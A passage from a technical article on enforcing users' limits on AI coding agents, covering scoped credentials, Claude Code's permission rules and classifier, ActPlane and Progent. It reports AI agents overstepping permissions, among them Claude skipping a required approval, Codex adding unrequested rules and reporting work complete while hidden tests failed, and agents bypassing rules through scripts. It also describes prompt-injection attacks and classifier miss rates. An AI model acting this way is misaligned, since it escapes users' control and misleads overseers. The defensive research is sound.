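- Create a database user that owns the staging tables, since PostgreSQL normally lets only a table's owner change its structure. The user gets no account on the production server. If both databases are on one server, the developer must also withdraw the general permission to connect to the production database, because PostgreSQL grants it to every user by default.
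- Remove the old token and any production passwords from everywhere the agent can read, including configuration files, environment variables and the cloud tool's saved login.

The developer no longer needs to know where the unlabelled address leads. If it is the production server, the agent's login fails.

These credentials do better than the earlier rule that blocked every command containing "prod". They stop four of the five forbidden actions, including the write to the live database through a numeric address, which that rule missed. They also allow the three harmless commands that the rule blocked. But the developer still has to decide whether "touch" includes reading. If the agent's log also contains four read-only queries to the live database, the errors are:

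| Agent's access to the live database | If "touch" means only changes | If "touch" includes reading |
|---|---|---|
| No account | 1 under-blocked, 4 over-blocked | 1 under-blocked, 0 over-blocked |
| Read-only account | 1 under-blocked, 0 over-blocked | 5 under-blocked, 0 over-blocked |

Only the push to the main branch, which deploys automatically, gets through in every case. The agent needs git to save its fix. Its git credential gives it no access to production, but the deployment system has that access and uses its own credential when the main branch changes. The agent's permissions alone would not reveal that its push can change production.

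The developer can close this gap at the git host by requiring a person to approve every change to the main branch. The agent then needs its own git account, because under the developer's account it might be able to approve its own change. Shared resources can leave similar gaps. If the staging token can read a password store that both environments use, the agent can find the production password there. Deleting from a shared bucket of uploads can also remove customers' files. To enforce the restriction fully, the developer has to trace everything the agent can change and find out which other programs respond to those changes.

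### Choosing permissions from the user's words

Few users would do all this for each task, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extension of OAuth in which the user signs a delegation token. This token refers to two others, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent, so a service can check who is acting for whom. The delegation token can also contain limits on the agent's permissions, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

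A language model translates the user's sentence into structured rules that limit the agent, and the user reviews them. In an example from South and colleagues, the user allows access to directories about "projectAlpha" but not to the financial folders. The model writes rules that list the project's resources and explicitly deny access to "financials2023". South and colleagues recommend limiting resources rather than tasks, because a program can list folders and databases but cannot easily list everything that counts as "drafting a report".

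In this example, a reviewer might also miss that rules allowing the whole project directory and denying one folder by name will allow a "financials2024" folder that someone creates later. A list of allowed folders would avoid this, although the user would have to extend it as the project grew. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

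*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works from the agent's plan instead of the user's restriction. It takes the list of tool calls the agent intends to make and finds the least permissive set of scopes that covers them. This can be hard because services often let several scopes authorise the same operation, as Google Calendar does for 24 of its 37 operations.

MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a tree, with a scope above another if it authorises everything the other does and more. For each scope $v$, the variable $x_v$ is 1 if the system selects it and 0 if not. $S_i$ is the set of scopes that the service accepts for planned call $i$. The system then solves

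$$\min \sum_{v} \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v:\ \mathrm{subtree}(v) \cap S_i \neq \varnothing} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every call } i, \qquad x_v \in \{0,1\}$$

The constraint requires every planned call to have at least one selected scope that covers it, either directly or through a scope lower in the tree. Each scope has a weight that depends on how many operations it authorises. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope fixes their variables at 1 and searches for the additional scopes with the lowest total weight.

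The agent begins with no permissions. When a plan needs permissions the agent lacks, MiniScope asks the user to allow them once, for the session or always, or to refuse. The agent receives only a session token, so it never sees a credential that it could leak or use elsewhere. MiniScope checks each call against the permissions linked to that token and attaches the user's real credential only if the call passes.

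As a baseline, the researchers gave language models the same plans and scope lists and asked them to choose the scopes. Proprietary models found the optimal set for 70% to 83% of requests, and open-source models for 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones might do better. Still, there is little reason to use a model for this step, because a solver is exact and takes little compute.

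Zhu and colleagues also found that six ready-made connections between ChatGPT or Claude and outside services requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permission for 50 operations, but its tools needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

However, the smallest grant for a plan doesn't necessarily respect the user's restriction. The agent writes the plan, so if it plans a deletion, MiniScope prompts the user to approve the smallest permission that allows it. The formula could include the restriction by setting $x_v = 0$ for every scope that covers a forbidden operation. If no solution remained, the system could report that the plan conflicted with the restriction instead of requesting permission. MiniScope as published leaves the decision to the user. In a simulation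 of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

There may also be no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish, using tasks generated from those tables. About 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had at least two minimal sufficient grants, neither of which contained the other. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. These rates don't measure how often agents encounter the problem in ordinary work.

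One of Xu's examples is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The scope `bigquery` covers 286 operations, including writes, while `cloud-platform.read-only` covers 565 operations across many more services. Choosing the scope with the fewest operations would favour `bigquery`, but a user who had said "don't change anything" would want the read-only scope, a preference that the plan doesn't include. Xu recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

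### AC4A and permissions on resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets users grant access to particular resources, such as one month of a calendar. Each permission combines an action with a place in a hierarchy, for example "read" with `Year(2026)::Month(June)`. The user can write "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule", have a language model draft the permission, and correct the draft before it takes effect.

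When an agent calls a tool under AC4A, a function written by the application's developer uses the call's arguments to work out which permissions it needs. AC4A allows the call only if the user has granted all of them. In a demonstration where the agent had permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the system blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. For agents that use a browser, AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

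This is closer to how people state restrictions than a scope for the whole calendar, but someone has to write and maintain the mapping from calls and page elements to resources. If a call is mapped only to January but also reads part of February, AC4A will let the extra data through. On web pages, any element missing from the mapping stays visible, so an incomplete mapping blocks too little. Sharma and Grossman consider this upkeep the most significant practical limitation. They demonstrate the system on case studies and do not measure how often the drafted permissions match what users meant.

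The permissions also last until someone removes them. If a user grants write access to a date so the agent can move one meeting, the agent can also delete another meeting that day.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set permissions, including MiniScope and AC4A. They found that none fully achieves all three properties they looked for: little effort from users, formally defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model. MiniScope has the last two, but they don't credit it with reducing users' effort. AC4A reduces effort by accepting ordinary language, but they don't count its enforcement as independent of a model, because an application's developer could use one inside the functions that AC4A relies on.

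### Restrictions that no scope expresses

The main limit of this approach is that the service's designers decide which scopes exist. A user can give an agent read-only access to Gmail because Google defined a scope for it. Someone who wants an agent to email only colleagues, or to spend no more than $100, may find no scope for that restriction. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports that Google's scopes are often too coarse even for ordinary apps, which have to download more data than they need and filter it themselves.

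A program between the agent and the service can add the missing checks, as MiniScope and AC4A do. Such a program could hold the broad credential and check each recipient against a list of colleagues. The restriction then depends on that program as well as on the service, and it fails if the agent can get the credential.

The services themselves could offer finer permissions. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a grant include details such as an amount and a recipient. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not enough, because some details are unknown when the user gives consent. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, the right amount depends on the balance Citi reports. Asking the user to approve the final amount would work for one payment, but people soon stop reading such prompts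 when they see many of them.

The PAuth system has each service work out from the user's task which calls to expect. For example, a language model at Chase translates the user's sentence once into a formula for the expected payment, which is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four. Citi signs the balance it returns, so the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about a payment of $101. In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which the researchers made by changing details such as amounts, tools or conditions.

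Those results assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully and that each service's model translates it correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that real tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could request more authority than the user intended. Every service involved would also have to adopt the system. PAuth is best suited to tasks such as payments, where the user's instruction determines the calls. An instruction such as "Fix the failing migration" doesn't determine the database commands, because the agent has to find the fault before anyone knows what the repair will be.

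## Claude Code and ActPlane: permission rules in coding agents

Nobody can list in advance the commands needed to repair a migration, so a coding agent's harness has to check each command when the model requests it. Claude Code does this with fixed rules, a session-wide setting and, by default, a second language model that reviews the first model's proposed actions. The fixed rules give the same result every time, but they use only the information in the tool call. ActPlane, a research system, runs its checks in the operating system, so it can also track what a command does after it starts.

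### How Claude Code decides a tool call

A permission rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` covers every shell command, while `Bash(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push`. Other patterns match file paths, as in `Read(./.env)`; web domains, as in `WebFetch(domain:example.com)`; or a particular tool from an MCP server. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call run without a prompt.

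Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. If a developer denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code refuses the listing as well. An allow rule therefore never weakens a denial, but a deny rule also can't express "no cloud commands except listing files". For that, the developer has to allow the listing and make the session refuse everything else.

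A denial also overrides permissions set elsewhere, whether it comes from a user's personal settings file, a project's repository, or managed settings that an administrator imposes on a whole organisation. A developer can also write a hook, a program that runs before each tool call and can inspect the full command. A hook can block a call that an allow rule would permit, but it cannot approve one that a deny rule blocks. Anthropic documents an exception for extensions called mods. A mod that the user has installed can approve a call despite a deny rule if the machine has neither managed settings nor an organisation's login.

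When no rule settles a call, the session's permission mode determines what happens. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes, and deny rules apply in all of them. In Manual mode, the user approves or rejects most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. "Accept edits" mode lets the agent change and delete files in its working directory without asking, and plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. "Don't ask" mode refuses anything that would otherwise need approval. "Bypass permissions" mode runs almost everything, and Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines. The sixth, auto mode, gives the decision to a second model.

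A user can add a deny rule while the agent is working, and Claude Code applies it from the next tool call. A correction typed into the chat reaches the model at about the same time, but it works only if the model follows it.

### "Don't touch production" as rules

The developer in the running example could write the restriction as four deny rules. Suppose the cloud provider's command is `cloud` and the agent reaches databases through `psql`, PostgreSQL's standard command-line program.

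| Deny rule | What it stops | What it misses or blocks by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| `Bash(cloud *prod-*)` | Restarting `prod-web-1`, deleting `prod-uploads` | Misses production resources with other names |
| `Bash(psql *prod-db*)` | Changing a table in `prod-db` | Misses the write to the live database through a numeric address |
| `Bash(git push *)` | Pushing to the main branch, which deploys automatically | Blocks pushes to every other branch too |
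| `Read(./config/production.env)` | Reading the production password with Claude Code's file tools | Misses a script that opens the file itself |

These rules stop four of the five forbidden actions and allow the three harmless commands that the hastily written "prod" rule blocked. But this result overstates how well such rules work, because whoever wrote them had already seen the log. A developer writing rules before the task starts has to guess which names and commands will come up.

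An ask rule would suit the push better, because the agent could then share its fix on another branch once the developer had looked at the command. For the database, an ask rule on every `psql` command would catch the numeric address, but it would also interrupt all the legitimate work on staging.

Claude Code checks a Bash rule against the text of a command. It splits a compound command into its parts and applies a deny rule if any part matches, but Anthropic says such a rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command and is not a security boundary around the program. Similarly, rules on file paths apply to the built-in file tools and to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading or writing a named file, but not to a Python script that opens the file.

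Claude Code's sandbox covers part of what the rules miss. It uses operating-system controls to limit which files and network hosts a shell command, and every process it starts, can reach. If the developer permits only the staging host, a script can't connect to the live database, however the script is written. Anthropic stresses that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox.

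The network limit restricts the cloud tool less, because the tool contacts the same provider for staging and production. The sandbox also applies only to shell commands. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox or container to isolate the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks as well.

The rules also need protection. Claude Code treats its own settings folder as a protected path, so an ordinary allow rule can't pre-approve a change to it. In auto mode, however, the second model approves or blocks the change. Managed settings are safer because editing a user or project settings file cannot lift an administrator's denial.

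### Auto mode: a model reviews the model

Claude Code's auto mode launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November it was the default mode for new sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, on every plan.

In auto mode, Claude Code still applies its rules first, but suspends allow rules so broad that they would let any program run. It then lets through read-only actions and most edits in the working directory. Nearly everything else goes to an LLM reviewer that Anthropic calls the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier blocks production deployments, forced pushes, mass deletion in cloud storage and many other risky actions. The agent receives a reason for each block and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no verdict,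 Claude Code refuses the action.

Users and administrators can add their own rules for the classifier in ordinary sentences. An explicit request from the user overrides a "soft" denial. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to clean up a repository does not authorise a forced push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. A "hard" denial applies whatever the user says. It ranks above other instructions, but it is not certain to work because a model still has to interpret it. A deny rule in the permission settings takes effect before the call reaches the classifier.

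Anthropic's case for auto mode rests largely on how poorly people review commands themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). In 110 cases, neither caught it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

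This study is good evidence that people stop reading approval prompts, but weaker evidence about restrictions like "don't touch production". The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. More importantly, the test commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a user's restriction often forbids something that looks routine, such as a push to the main branch. The published results also omit how often the classifier blocked harmless commands.

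Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work. When the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so its miss rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

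In a third test, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all permission checks off, so the classifier had little room to lower the rate.

One case inside Anthropic more closely resembles enforcing a user's restriction. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the action because it didn't match the request. Anthropic still says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

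### What happens to a restriction typed in the chat

In auto mode, the classifier also applies restrictions that the user states in the conversation, so they don't depend on the agent alone. If the user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions even where its default rules would allow them. The block lasts until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met.

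That is what Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" required. But Claude Code doesn't store such a sentence as a rule. Anthropic explains that the classifier rereads it from the transcript at each check, so a restriction can be lost if compaction removes the message containing it. The restriction is then missing for both the agent and the classifier, so the classifier can't protect against the failure Yue described. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic tells users to add a deny rule.

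A user who can't express the restriction as a pattern can put it in `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. The classifier reads that file too. Putting the restriction there avoids the problem with compaction, but both the agent and the classifier still have to interpret it correctly.

The running example shows how the classifier can misinterpret a restriction even when it can see it. By default, the classifier treats any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive, which helps with `prod-web-1`. It also allows pushes to the repository's main branch by default. "Don't touch production" should override that permission, but the classifier has to know that a push to main changes production. When Claude Code itself sends the request for review, the classifier sees the user's messages, `CLAUDE.md` and most of the agent's tool calls, but none of the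 results. Anthropic leaves out the results so that hostile text in a file or web page can't influence the verdict. If only a configuration file mentions automatic deployment, the agent may have read it, but the classifier won't have seen its contents. The developer can fix this by describing the deployment in `CLAUDE.md` or in the settings that describe the company's systems to the classifier.

### Permissions in other agents

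Claude Code's users can at least look up which of their restrictions a program enforces. Michael and Roesner, who also reviewed research systems, tested five other commercial products in May and June 2026 and found them much harder to predict. The five were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. Where an agent offered permissions, they granted a few, such as access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They then requested tasks under each available setting, withdrew the permission and tried again.

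The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. The log is direct evidence, but Claude's explanation is weak evidence for the same reason as the "confessions" of the agents that deleted data. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They could prevent it only by blocking the tool.

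In Claude Cowork, they could not withdraw access to a folder after granting it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access when they reopened it. As far as they could tell, ending that access permanently required using the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app.

In ordinary chat, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, with no apparent way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and used Gmail without the approval that ordinary chat required. Codex had a setting, off by default, that could send actions to a reviewing model. Once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session, though users could turn it off again.

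These tests covered closed products over a few weeks, and the products' behaviour may have changed since. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. If that happens, a reviewing model will decide more often than the "Needs approval" label once suggested, though this will now be an announced feature.

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the controls that 21 production agents offered in April 2026. They found that 16 agents let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 14 accepted written policies. None relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent, which Wang, Li and Tian took as large-scale evidence that human decisions are indispensable. Anthropic's later change of default weakens that argument,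 as does Anthropic's finding that testers approved most dangerous commands. Still, only a person can supply some facts, such as whether a copy of the customer table may go into staging, and asking about that once is more useful than asking for approval of 50 commands.

The research prototypes have the opposite fault. Michael and Roesner began with 30 papers and projects and kept the 21 that covered tool-using agents and gave users a concrete way to set permissions. Of these, 12 try to reduce the user's effort, usually by accepting ordinary language or predicting a policy from the request. Eleven define their rules formally, and 12 enforce them without relying on a model's judgment. Five of the systems that try to reduce effort also enforce their rules this way.

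Michael and Roesner find that no system fully achieves all three, but they list one system, FORGE, under all three headings without explaining what it lacks. They consider the combination achievable. The difficulty is that a model saves the user effort by turning a sentence into a rule, but it can misinterpret the sentence. None of the 21 systems has formally verified enforcement code.

The prototypes also handle corrections poorly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two adjust their policies after the user allows or refuses an action, but provide no way to undo the adjustment. A system that fixes its policy when the task begins can't turn "stop deleting things" into a rule halfway through. Most of the commercial agents let users change their settings, but a change may not affect permissions already in use,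 as with Cowork's folder access.

### Four coding agents and one rules file

Many projects rely on a written rules file alone. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave the same 278-word file to four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model. He switched off their permission prompts to measure the effect of the file by itself.

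On small programming tasks with hidden tests, the file changed the scores of three agents by less than 2.5 percentage points, but Codex's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Two rules in the file conflicted. One required any operation that a client might retry to check for a special key, so that a repeated payment, for example, would not go through twice. The other required agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and the tasks did not mention keys. Three agents followed the task, but Codex added the key requirement, so its programs rejected the hidden tests' requests, which never included a key. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported the task complete and its own tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests did.

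Dhuri accepts that Codex's interpretation was defensible, because the file also contained an instruction to choose the strictest reading of any ambiguous requirement. Anyone compiling this file into enforced rules would have faced the same choice, and enforcing the strict reading would have imposed Codex's result on all four agents.

Dhuri also tested three of the agents on four boundaries of the kind that users set, and added a rule for each to the rules file. The boundaries included a service that refused a request and a documented shortcut that would destroy data. For three of the four, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate used no model. It checked each request against a fixed list, refused the forbidden ones and kept a log. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode,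 and the gate blocked them all. The same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs that had no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules.

Because of an error in Dhuri's script, agents with the rules file were never tested on these three boundaries without the gate. The experiment therefore can't show how often the file alone would have stopped them, and the difference between 3 attempts and 2 is far too small to support a conclusion. The result for the gate is clearer, but it depended on favourable conditions. Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance, and the agents' container could reach only the mock service and the model's provider.

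### From the tool call to the kernel

A check in a harness's tool layer covers less than Dhuri's gate. When the agent asks to run `python fix.py`, the harness checks only that command. The script then opens files, starts other programs and connects to databases through the operating system. These steps aren't tool calls, so they don't go back to the harness for approval. A rule on `git commit` therefore doesn't catch a commit made inside the script.

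Programs need the kernel, the core of the operating system, to carry out these steps. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the check there, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. ActPlane's programs run when a process starts another program, opens, writes or deletes a file, or connects to a network address.

A sandbox also relies on the kernel, but it usually decides from a fixed list of files and hosts. ActPlane can take earlier events into account, using labels. When Claude Code starts, for instance, ActPlane can give its process the label `AGENT`, and every process it starts receives the same label. Labels also travel with data, from a file to the process that reads it and from a process to the file it writes. If $L(x)$ is the set of labels on $x$, then whenever information may pass from $x$ to $y$, ActPlane updates

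$$L(y) \leftarrow L(y) \cup L(x)$$

This is a form of information-flow control. It can enforce "data read from `.env` must not reach the network", where `.env` is a file that often contains passwords. A process that reads the file acquires its label, and a rule blocks any process with that label from connecting to the network. Like Schneider's rule against sending after reading, this rule blocks more than it needs to. The problem grows over time because labels normally stay on for the rest of the session. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process for unrelated work.

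### "No commit until the tests pass"

One of ActPlane's example rules comes from a project in the programming language Go and applies to the instruction to run the tests before committing. It has five parts:

| Part of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `kill exec "git" "commit"` | Ends a process that starts as `git commit` |
| `if AGENT` | Limits the rule to the agent and the processes it has started |
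| `unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0` | Makes an exception if Go's test command has run and reported success |
| `since write "**/*.go"` | Requires that success to be more recent than the last change to a Go source file |
| `because`, with a message | Tells the agent to run the tests before committing |

If $t_{\text{test}}$ is the time of the last successful test run and $t_{\text{write}}$ the time of the last change to a Go file, the agent may commit only when

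$$t_{\text{test}} > t_{\text{write}}$$

This works like the monitor with the states "tested" and "untested". Under the `since` part, an edit cancels an earlier test pass. ActPlane applies the rule whether the agent requests the commit directly or a script makes it.

The rule still depends on how its author interpreted the instruction. It does not cover changes to other kinds of file, so a developer could edit a SQL migration and commit it without rerunning the tests. Any successful run of `go test` also satisfies the rule, even one that covers only one part of the project, although the message specifies all the tests.

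A rule can also use `block`, which stops an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which lets it proceed and sends the agent a message. `kill` acts just after the operation, so in the commit rule it ends `git` once the process has started. Only `block` and `kill` prevent anything. Zheng and colleagues had a Codex agent with GPT-5.5 translate 607 written rules from real projects, and 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent. All 607 translations compiled, two of them on a second attempt, for about 3 cents each. Compiling only checks that a rule is well formed, so a rule that compiles may still not capture what its author meant.

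### Keeping inherited rules out of the agent's reach

Zheng and colleagues want agents to write some of the rules, because the agent has usually read the repository and can identify the command that runs its tests. But an agent that could also delete rules could remove its own restrictions, so ActPlane separates rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts from those that the agent adds later.

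Each agent runs in a domain, which covers its process and everything that process starts. A domain contains its parent's rules plus any of its own:

$$\text{policy}(D) = \text{policy}(\text{parent}(D)) \cup \text{local}(D)$$

An agent can add a rule or narrow what a sub-agent may do. A checker inside the kernel examines each proposed change and rejects any that would remove or alter an inherited rule or clear an inherited label. It also rejects new labels that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule, because they would disable the rule without changing its text.

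ActPlane's strong guarantee covers only inherited rules. Whoever writes a rule can also switch it off within their own domain, so an agent can drop a restriction it has imposed on itself. If the user types a new restriction during a session and the agent turns it into a rule of its own, the rule may help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, but Zheng and colleagues don't claim it will hold against a compromised agent.

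### How well ActPlane works

To compare ActPlane with other methods, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 written rules from 15 repositories and had a model generate five coding sessions for each. Three of the five broke the rule, either directly or indirectly through another program, and two obeyed it. A session that broke the rule counted as a success if the agent went back to following it after the system stepped in, while a session that obeyed the rule counted as a failure if the system interfered.

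| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Wrong interventions, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks labelled data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly. The difference came from violations inside a script or another program, where the three tool-layer methods sometimes caught almost nothing.

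ActPlane detected nearly as many violations without explanations as with them (75.4% against 77.2%), but explanations made agents much more likely to return to compliance. Agents did so in 97.7% of detected cases when they received an explanation, compared with 31.4% when they received only a refusal. The version without explanations also had far fewer wrong interventions, probably because a `notify` rule has no effect if the agent never receives its message.

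Full ActPlane still interfered wrongly in 18 of 76 compliant sessions (24%), 17 of them because a model had translated a rule too broadly. Rules that were too narrow missed violations. After receiving evidence of the 28 failures, the translating model revised its rules once, which corrected 26 of the failures. This result comes from the same sessions, so it doesn't show how well the revised rules would work on new ones.

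The comparison provides little evidence about auto mode, because the reviewing model in the first row was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The same model also acted as the agent and judged the results. A second run with a larger DeepSeek model produced the same ranking. People checked 50 randomly chosen decisions by the judge, along with those it had flagged as doubtful, and agreed with all of them.

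ActPlane adds little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, it slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues measured these slowdowns while no rule was being broken.

The gains were smaller on complete coding tasks. Compared with no enforcement, ActPlane raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 points, but the score for compliance by only 2.8, on 21 tasks from the OctoBench benchmark that were chosen because they contained rules an operating system could enforce.

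The last test used 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which the requested work involves something harmful, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. A model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. The rules stopped 78 of these, or 74%, but also fired on 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without them. These results show that ActPlane can block harmful acts described in a request, but they don't measure how well it enforces a user's restrictions, because a model wrote the rules by looking for danger in the request.

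The 28 unsafe cases that got through involved harm that the kernel can't detect. In some, the harm was in the wording of a chat message or in the contents of a file, and ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents. In others, the agent uploaded a file or changed a database inside a separate service, where ActPlane had no check.

The last of these limits applies to "Don't touch production". ActPlane could stop any program on the developer's machine from connecting to the live database, even by numeric address. But when the agent uses the cloud tool to restart `prod-web-1`, the restart happens on the provider's computers. The kernel on the developer's machine can detect only a connection to the provider, which work on staging also needs. To allow staging work but block the restart, the developer still needs a cloud credential that works only for staging.

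## Progent and NOMOS: a language model writes the policy and a program enforces it

Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only five both try to spare users effort and enforce their rules without a model. Progent and NOMOS aim to do both by having a language model write the policy and an ordinary program then decide each tool call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy from the user's request and revises it while the agent works. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles the policy once, in advance, from a standing document such as an airline's rules for its service agents.

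### Progent's rules

A Progent rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. By default, the fallback returns a message telling the agent why the call failed, so the agent can try another way. It can also end the run or ask the user what to do.

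Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. The set of calls that a policy $P$ lets through is therefore

$$A(P) = \mathrm{Allow}(P) \setminus \mathrm{Forbid}(P)$$

where $\mathrm{Allow}(P)$ and $\mathrm{Forbid}(P)$ are the calls that match at least one rule of each kind. A tool that the policy's author forgot is unavailable, whereas in Claude Code an unmatched call goes to the session's permission mode.

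### Drafting and updating the policy

A model drafts the first policy from the list of tools and the user's request, before the agent has read any emails or web pages. Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and nobody can tell which tools the agent will need until it opens the email.

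| What the agent has just learned | Change to the policy | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email with that subject | Initial policy |
| The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Expansion |
| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Allow Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing |
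| A recent email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | If the model is fooled, it proposes allowing `send_email` | Expansion |

After each tool call, a model decides whether the result could matter for the policy. It makes this decision without seeing the result, so hostile text can't influence it. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy $P'$. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, then checks whether

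$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If so, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes three tools and adds one. In the last row of the table, the injected email may fool the model, but the solver still detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

The approver can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a setting that either accepts all expansions or rejects them all. With automatic acceptance, the solver still classifies each update, but nothing stops an expansion.

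### Progent on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives an agent ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, and plants hostile instructions in the data the agent's tools return. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both to run the agent and to write the policies.

| Policy | Attack success rate |
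|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Model-written, never updated | 2.5% |
| Model-written, every expansion accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| Model-written, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Updates reduced the attack success rate even when they were accepted automatically, probably because many of them narrowed the policy. Only 6% of updates expanded the policy, so a person would have had little to review. The 0% figure depends on a reviewer careful enough never to allow `send_money` without limiting the recipient.

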